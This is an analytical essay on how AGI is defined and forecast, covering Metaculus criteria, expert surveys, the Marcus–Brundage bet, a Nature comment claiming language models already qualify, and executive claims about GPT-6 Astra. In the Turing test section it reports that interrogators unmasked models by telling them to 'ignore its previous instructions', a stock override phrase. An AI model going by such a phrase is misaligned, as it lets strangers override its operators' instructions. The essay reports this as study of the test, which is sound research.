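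The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that Benaich doesn't define AGI, whereas AI Futures Project forecasts a specific milestone, its Automated Coder. Benaich grades his own predictions a year later, and gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous ten. Without a definition, he could defend a hit, a partial hit or a miss if a model in 2027 can do most of a lawyer's work but can't retain information about clients from one day to the next.

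### Two lists of tests

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has run two questions about AGI since 2020, each with four tests. The easier one now asks about "weakly general AI", but its original wording, preserved in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, used the same four tests to define AGI itself. The harder one asks about the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a play-money betting market on Manifold, uses the same criteria as the harder question.

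| Area | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a prize for programs that judges can't tell from people in a text chat | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
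| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem |
| Action | Learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

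Answering a Winograd question means working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a person knows at once that "it" is the trophy. Metaculus expects a typical college-educated person to pass the easier list comfortably, while only some people need to be able to pass the harder one.

Both questions require "a single unified software system" to pass all four tests, so developers can't simply connect four specialised programs. The system must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game. Under the original wording of the easier question, either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers is enough. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

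### Which tests systems have passed

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted three of the four easier tests as met, all except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT.

His count is somewhat generous. GPT-3's best published score on the original Winograd questions was just under 90%, and it scored below 80% on Winogrande, the harder version that Metaculus gives as an example. Stronger models have since come out, so this probably no longer matters.

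Whether GPT-4 met the SAT condition is less clear. It scored well above the required 600 points, but the original wording allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than that, and outsiders can't check.

Whether a system passes the conversation test depends on the judges. GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute chats in a 2025 experiment, but expert judges with more time might have recognized it as a machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the conversation test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent.

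Mollick's three results came from three different models, but a newer language model could probably achieve all three. The single-system rule matters more for Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human score on the game in 2020, but it could not hold a conversation or sit an exam. It also learned from billions of frames, and a single billion would take more than six months of continuous play.

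*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tests Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on a home-made platform game meant to resemble the first level. Operator didn't play especially well, but it corrected its mistakes and tried new strategies. The author thought Operator could handle the reasoning needed to explore such a game, and treated seeing the screen and timing the moves as separate problems.

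More recent evidence suggests that a language model could now do it. Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours of recorded play for less than $600. The game froze while Astra computed its next move. Metaculus requires "standard controls" and counts the equivalent of real-time play, so the voters would have to decide whether such pauses are allowed.

Leading models have exceeded the MMLU average on the harder list and can probably solve its programming problems. There seems to be no public demonstration of a system passing the two-hour conversation test or building the model Ferrari. Both Metaculus questions were still open in late October 2026.

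Requiring a system to pass all four tests sets a minimum standard for very few abilities. The harder question could therefore remain unresolved for years after a system had become better than people at all mental work, because the system still failed the Ferrari test.

The same lists leave other weaknesses untested. None of the tests on the harder list requires a system to remember anything the next day, so a model that scored zero for long-term memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition could still qualify as Metaculus' "first general AI system".

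### How the dates moved

The community median is the date by which Metaculus forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The August 2025 figure below comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and the October 2025 figures come from a copy of Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

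| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Over the last year in the table, the harder question's median moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the easier one's moved by only about six weeks. When a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, a date that passed without the question resolving. One Manifold participant bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the Atari game and the single-system rule.

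The forecasts are also very uncertain. In the latest copy, the middle half of the distribution runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for the easier question, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder one.

The first of these dates was already in the past. This may not be a mistake, because the easier question resolves to the day when someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges recognise it much later. Some forecasters may think an existing model will turn out to qualify. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

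### Nearly the same question, 69 years apart

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked about two events:

- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labor** exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.

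In both cases, respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. They also had to consider whether the machines were feasible, even if no one adopted them.

The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, and full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2116. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first. Different respondents answered the two questions, however, so the 69-year gap doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves.

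AI Impacts does not know what caused the gap, but it suggests several explanations. One is a framing effect, in which people answer differently depending on how a question describes the same event. "Task" may make people think of something small, such as translating a page, and "occupation" of a whole career, such as a surgeon's. People may also disagree about whether an occupation is only a collection of tasks.

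The rest of the questionnaire differed too. Respondents answering about machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those answering about labor first considered particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them concentrate on the jobs hardest to automate.

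A newer survey reportedly puts the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence at 2042, five years earlier than before. That change is small compared with the difference that the wording of the question made in 2023.

### A panel that judges its own forecast

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more detailed definition. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For the panel, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

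- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition settles several things that OpenAI's charter leaves open. It names the people, a share of tasks, a base year and a maximum cost. If a translator charges $100 for a job, the system may cost up to $500, whereas AI Impacts requires it to cost less than the translator. (A footnote in the same article describes AGI more loosely, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

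Under the 90% rule, a system can have some weaknesses within an occupation, but it cannot fail at any occupation. A system that did every desk job brilliantly except social work would not qualify. Uneven capabilities therefore make this definition hard to meet, though not as hard as one that requires success at every task.

The institute asked for the probability that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they would agree if they did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050. Assuming agreement this century, experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. The median year was 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

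An 80% chance that AGI is recognized this century, with half of that chance falling by 2050, gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

The dates also don't follow the difficulty of the definitions. The institute excludes physical work, allows exceptions and accepts a more expensive machine, yet its median date is later than AI Impacts' median of 2047 from three years earlier. The two surveys had different respondents, and the institute also requires a commercial product that most of its panel recognises.

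The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. At the start of the survey, the longest software tasks that a model could complete with 80% reliability took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. These errors concern near-term abilities and don't show how long the last few occupations will take to automate.

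### Bets with a list of tasks

Some people have offered to bet on their definitions of AGI. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his expectation of AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus had listed five achievements for the original wager, including following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Musk would win if AI managed at least three. He did not take the bet.

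Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks in December 2024:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
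4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays on the same terms.
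9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity, whereas Brundage would give $20,000 if he lost. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

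According to the bettors, ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two require experts, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. If AI does all six of the easier tasks, Brundage still needs it to do two of the hardest. Formalising proofs looks like the most attainable of those, particularly since Marcus and Brundage relaxed the requirement to 20 papers that rely on mathematics already in a computer-readable library. The bet could then depend on whether the judges think a novel written by AI deserves a Pulitzer. Brundage could lose on that point even if a system matched most adults at everything they normally do.

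In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Forecasters on a related question gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed earlier would happen before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because the bet has an earlier deadline, a higher pass mark and harder tasks.

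No one has won yet, and the judges have not ruled. Marcus (2026), who has a stake in the answer, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026, the day Astra came out, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 bring it closer to the fourth task, but that task covers "almost any new video game", a much broader range than ARC-AGI-3's small, untimed grid games.

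### When the list stops working

The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019, a few months before Metaculus opened a question that used it as a standard. Because the contest has stopped, the people judging that question have to estimate what would have won.

MMLU has a different defect. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, including wrong answers in the key. A system with perfect knowledge of virology might therefore score below the 75% that the harder Metaculus question requires in every subject. Correcting the questions would fix this, but the forecasters were predicting performance on the uncorrected ones.

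The same benchmark appears in a bet that Matthew Barnett and a colleague, Tamay, offered at even odds. They expected no more than one of several events to happen by 1 January 2026. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one event was a score above 80% on every MMLU task. Another was a training run using more than 10³⁰ calculations or hardware worth $1 billion. The training run is a measure of investment, so it could have happened even if the resulting model was disappointing.

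A sound test can also go unused. Companies gain little from having a new model explore a game from 1984, and they have mostly moved on from APPS and the Winograd questions to harder benchmarks. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported in March that forecasters expected "weak AGI" later than they had before ChatGPT. The date had probably come to depend on when somebody would bother to finish the Atari test, since forecasters are unlikely to have thought that AI had gone backwards.

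Marcus and Brundage allow their judges to decide that a task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no one has built a system for it. But two reasonable judges could reach different conclusions about a system that doesn't exist.

A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Metaculus included Montezuma's Revenge because a player has to explore an unfamiliar world with few rewards. Players have since published maps and walkthroughs of all 24 rooms. A language model that had read them could navigate the game without being able to explore a new one. A model could also write a specialised program to play the game, and the voters would have to decide whether the two formed one "unified" system.

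The harder list may have the same problem. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not consider the system that eventually passes to be AGI. This is weak evidence, because the market had only a few traders and one person's judgement settles it. But the creator's worry is reasonable, since a model that could never learn a new skill might pass all four tests.

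Settling a question by panel vote, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, avoids relying on contests that no longer run or tests with faulty answer keys. But the forecast then becomes partly a prediction of what experts will say, and readers can easily misinterpret it. The comments on *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the institute's panel, discuss an earlier result that the institute had presented as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say the world looked most like that scenario. This is different from a 23% probability, because someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the scenario would see almost no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected its report.

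## The argument in Nature that language models already qualify

In February 2026, when forecasters still expected the first general AI system to be years away, four academics argued in a Nature comment that AGI had already arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) is an opinion article, not a peer-reviewed study. Two of the academics are philosophers, and the others work on machine learning and linguistics. Executives of AI companies later made similar claims about newer models.

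### Earlier claims

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper about an early version of GPT-4. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts, they showed the model solving novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They called it an early, still incomplete AGI.

That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, went further and wrote that the leading models already had the most important parts of AGI. They predicted that people would one day recognise these models as the first examples of AGI, much as they now recognise ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. In April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he thought OpenAI's o3 was AGI. He invited people to ask it lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter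 they had expected AGI to be.

Cowen's test depends on what each person expected. Chen and his co-authors instead give an argument, so critics can dispute specific steps.

### The argument in steps

It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of thinking or superhuman performance.
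3. We attribute it to other people because of how they behave, converse and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
4. Behaviour that is good enough evidence in a person is good enough evidence in a machine.
5. Current language models behave competently across many fields, often at an expert's level.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

Breadth here covers mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth means performing strongly in them. Chen and colleagues say any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, counting people as generally intelligent but not a pocket calculator, however well it calculates.

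For the fifth step, they sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California San Diego. The lowest, the "Turing-test level", requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They say that frontier models meet both. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, but they don't insist on it because hardly any human has made such discoveries either. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci's critical summary in Italian, also lists solving new mathematical problems, passing professional exams, writing working code and transferring skills between distant fields.

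The argument's first step is to assume that humans have general intelligence, as Chen's group thinks Turing would have. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran questions this step in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He isn't convinced that Turing would have agreed. Chollet and LeCun also regard human intelligence as specialised. These objections do little to weaken the argument, because it is comparative. Chen says that current models have general intelligence *insofar as* individual humans do, and that could be true even if neither is fully general.

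### Turing's imitation game

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, who each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. If the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version of the game at UC San Diego. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment.) They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator chatted with another participant and an AI system in side-by-side windows, and had up to five minutes to choose the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which typically had eight messages each.

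The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two kinds of instructions. In the basic version, they asked the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some recent news. In the other, they also asked it to play a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The software delayed each message to imitate reading and typing. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o with the basic instructions and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

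The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system as the human:

| System | Overall | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

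Each game had one human and one machine, so guessing would give 50%. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than that, and so more often than the real people it played against. This was a big advance on the results in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), where interrogators judged one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games and actual humans to be human in 66%.

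Turing set a lower standard, predicting that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, as interrogators identified it correctly 64% of the time.

I don't think the 73% is much evidence of general intelligence, though. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success, but it only gave instructions for acting the part, including one not to pretend to have wide knowledge. GPT-4o and ELIZA did about equally well, although only GPT-4o can answer questions on law, chemistry and history. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

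Most interrogators did not test for intelligence either. They made small talk in 61% of the games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how the other player would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct measure of intelligence.

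In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus go further and call the test easy to game. They cite Eugene Goostman, an older chatbot that posed as a teenage boy. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 experiment, because GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than a real person the judge was also chatting with. But it is a fair criticism of the comment, because passing the lowest tier shows only that a model can chat, so the case for general intelligence has to come from the expert tier.

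### Objections and replies

Chen's group answers ten objections to its conclusion. One popular objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them and must therefore fail on new problems. One reply is that models have solved new problems in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues counter that the models' proofs mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős were obscure rather than deep. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a long debate on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes a paper on AI solutions to some of Erdős's questions. Its authors say that the right expert could easily have solved each one.

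Still, mathematicians also recombine known techniques, and an easy problem can be new. The critics had better evidence the month after the comment was published, when leading language models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had matched human efficiency on them. With that result, the reply refutes the claim that language models *must* fail on new problems, but it doesn't show that they handle novelty as well as people do outside small, tidy games.

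Some contributors to Leiter Reports put the objection in statistical terms, saying that models can interpolate, or fill gaps between known examples, but can't extrapolate beyond them. Given the temperature at noon and at two o'clock, estimating it for one o'clock is interpolation, and predicting it for midnight is extrapolation. Another contributor points out that this distinction is hard to apply to data with thousands of dimensions, where almost any new input lies outside the range of the examples. That seems right to me, so calling what models do "only interpolation" doesn't establish much of a limit unless the critic specifies what it rules out.

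A related complaint is that models know only words. The authors reply that language is our best tool for capturing knowledge about reality. Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs the blog, has a good counterexample. He says that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions. Judges sometimes decide for policy or political reasons that they leave out of the opinion. Another contributor argues that newer training methods don't rely only on copying text. Even so, somebody would still have to supply the missing reasons or a way to discover them.

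The authors call it anthropocentric to object that language models have no body. They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Hawking is a weak example because he grew up with a working body and fell ill as a young man. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without a body. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, adds that defenders of embodiment think a general intelligence has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, but don't insist that its body be human.

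The alien example is more persuasive, and I think the reply succeeds for anyone who limits AGI to cognitive tasks, as DeepMind does. A system can get feedback from a program that crashes or a user who complains. Physical experience may well make some things easier to learn, but then systems without it should fail in particular ways. One contributor to Leiter Reports describes such a failure. When asked to draw a possum with labelled body parts, models drew a decent possum but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for instance. An engineer in the same discussion expected better training on images to fix this within a few years.

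Chen and his co-authors concede that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers but only when asked, and argue that such an oracle would still be intelligent.

This reply is plausible as a claim about intelligence, but Conner objects that it is too hasty as a claim about *general* intelligence. He thinks it reasonable to expect a general intelligence to form new goals when circumstances change. Suppose a shop's bookkeeper notices that a supplier has stopped sending invoices, works out that somebody may have changed the address, and rings to check, all without being asked. An oracle could answer every question about the missing invoices, but it wouldn't help an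 owner who didn't know there was anything to ask. Noticing the problem is a cognitive task that people do, so a system that only answers questions has a gap in its abilities.

Language models' lack of independent goals may be a smaller gap than it looks. A contributor to Leiter Reports describes it as mostly a product decision, since companies want predictable systems. If so, the relevant evidence is what a model does when it has more freedom, and the oracle analogy includes no such evidence.

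One objection is that current models have no lasting memory. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, a July 2026 paper that criticises both enthusiasts and sceptics, lists persistent learning among the abilities models lack. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for this ability. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and says such deficits don't show that somebody lacks general intelligence.

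Henry Molaison's case supports Duffy's point about people. But the comment starts by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and many of those tasks require remembering what happened last week. The reply therefore defends the claim that the system is intelligent, but not the claim that it can do nearly everything a person can.

One objection is that language models need vast amounts of data to learn concepts, while children need only a few examples. Chen's group replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is no worse a player than one who took a year. That is true of chess, but applying it to intelligence assumes that intelligence is the skill a system ends up with, which Chollet denies.

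**Hallucination.** People also have false memories and biases, the authors say, and often assert them confidently. So errors alone can't disqualify a machine. Another commenter on Daily Nous raises a better objection, about knowing when one might be wrong. A philosophy professor can say roughly which parts of an answer are shaky. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models still gave confident ratings. The Nature comment's point about human error doesn't answer this objection. However, the experiment dates from 2025, and newer models might have reduced the weakness.

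### Whether behaviour is enough

Several critics reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence altogether. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, asks readers of Daily Nous to imagine a gigantic table that lists a good reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent, only the people who wrote it.

Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says it is beside the point, because the example shows that good behaviour and intelligence are different things. He is right that they are different, but the comment's argument requires only that good behaviour be evidence of intelligence. The impossibility of the table matters a lot to that argument, because any real machine that answers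 well over such a huge range must be doing something other than looking up stored conversations.

I find Maudlin's second argument more troubling for the comment. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that something is fruit. If you learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, and that the store might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. He thinks we should likewise use everything we know about how a machine was made, and that doing so isn't bias.

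Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, applies the point to the AI industry, arguing that because engineers optimised language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, it is circular to treat such text as proof of thought. The philosopher Edward Feser similarly says the *Nature* comment begs the question.

This is a serious problem for conversation, where the interrogator can check little beyond whether the machine seems thoughtful, but much less of one for a proof or a program. Unlike an imitation apple, which has no juice, an "imitation" proof that passes every check is still a proof. Salvaggio more or less accepts this for code, since a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He thinks the distinction matters for consoling a lonely person and understanding police violence. Those examples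 are reasonable, but they concern experience and companionship more than problem solving.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that the comment treats both people and models as black boxes, although only the human mind is one. In his view, we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, but we can explain a language model's behaviour as statistical prediction of the next word fragment. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to show behaviour that this mechanism can't fully account for.

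This standard is too strict. Everything a machine does has some explanation in terms of its mechanism, so no machine that we understood could pass. People would also fail once neuroscientists fully explained the brain, and it would be odd to conclude that they were no longer intelligent. Knowing what a model learned to predict also doesn't explain how it solves a hard problem, just as knowing that the human brain evolved to survive and reproduce doesn't explain how people do algebra. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's authors, admits in Johnson's article that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

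Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus draw on cognitive science's experience with behaviourism. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, but this did not mean that they could reason flexibly. The lesson is sound for a single task. It is harder to apply to a system that sorts photographs, drafts contracts and proves theorems, because that range is a reason to reconsider whether the system reasons flexibly. The news experiment supports their case, but it is also an argument for better behavioural tests, because researchers found the difference between people and models by watching what each of them did.

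Some of the critics' other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few firms earn meaningful returns from it. But Chen's group had already denied that profitability is part of intelligence, and firms can be slow to use even a very capable system. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger make a different argument in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), which was published four days after the comment and doesn't mention it. They say that human intelligence is collective, so comparing a model with one person is a category error. That objection would also apply to every human intelligence test, because these tests compare individuals too.

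### From general intelligence to AGI

The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the comment's question is the wrong one. In *Turing cycles*, he objects that its authors treat "Artificial General Intelligence" as though it meant only "general intelligence" in a machine. He says that people adopted "AGI" for something beyond ordinary AI, and that the term evokes superintelligence and science-fiction robots. He also thinks human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

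Goertzel's circle was using the term "AGI" by about 2002, so Magnus is not quite right to call it recent and blame it on the marketing of machine learning as AI. His main point still holds. Readers who see "AGI" in a headline may think of OpenAI's charter or of mass unemployment, and evidence that a model is broadly intelligent doesn't show that it meets OpenAI's definition or could replace most workers.

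Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen's group of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they describe as robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. Early definitions varied, however. Gubrud defined AGI by the work it could do, while Pennachin and Goertzel asked for learning and autonomy. The critics are right by Pennachin and Goertzel's standard, because the Nature comment drops autonomy and accepts slow learning.

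The comment also uses two different standards. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that its authors start with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss some human abilities as anthropocentric requirements. Elsewhere they ask only for "sufficient" breadth and depth. An uneven system can meet the second standard but not the first. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related complaint that benchmarks in general don't assess everything general intelligence needs.

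Chen argues that no individual can do every cognitive task, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. But people's gaps are mostly in things they never learned. A physicist may be unable to draft a contract, and a solicitor may know no physics, yet both can remember what a client told them yesterday and notice when a colleague has gone quiet. The models of February 2026 could help with the physics and the contract, but they lacked some of the abilities that the physicist and the solicitor shared. The argument makes a good case that those models were intelligent over a very wide range, but it doesn't show that they met its initial definition, which required them to do almost everything a person can.

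## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

In September 2026, seven months after Chen and colleagues made their case for language models in general, the heads of two companies made a similar claim about one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both companies stood to gain from the claim.

### What the executives said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on 3 September, the day Astra came out, that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra itself. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), The Washington Post understood him to say that Astra does qualify. Siegler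 (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, describes his answer as "yes-ish", which seems about right.

Brockman emphasized computer use most, meaning the ability to work through a screen as a person does. He told reporters that Astra can handle spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often faster than people. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, adds that Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment but now thinks it has come piece by piece. If so, picking the first AGI is partly a matter of taste, and Brockman described the choice of Astra only as "reasonable".

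Android Authority noted at the launch that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. The body of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and uses the letters AGI only in the names of benchmarks.

Sam Altman had dismissed the term days earlier, according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*, which draws on a Guardian report. On the Sources podcast he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance. He also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes both remarks. They suggest that he and Brockman disagreed less about Astra's abilities than about whether the label matters.

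Three days after the launch, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He first said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 Nvidia chips, then deleted that post and gave the number as 100,000. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had declared AGI twice before. One of those times, in March, he defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He didn't mention that test in September, and there is no sign that Astra has passed it.

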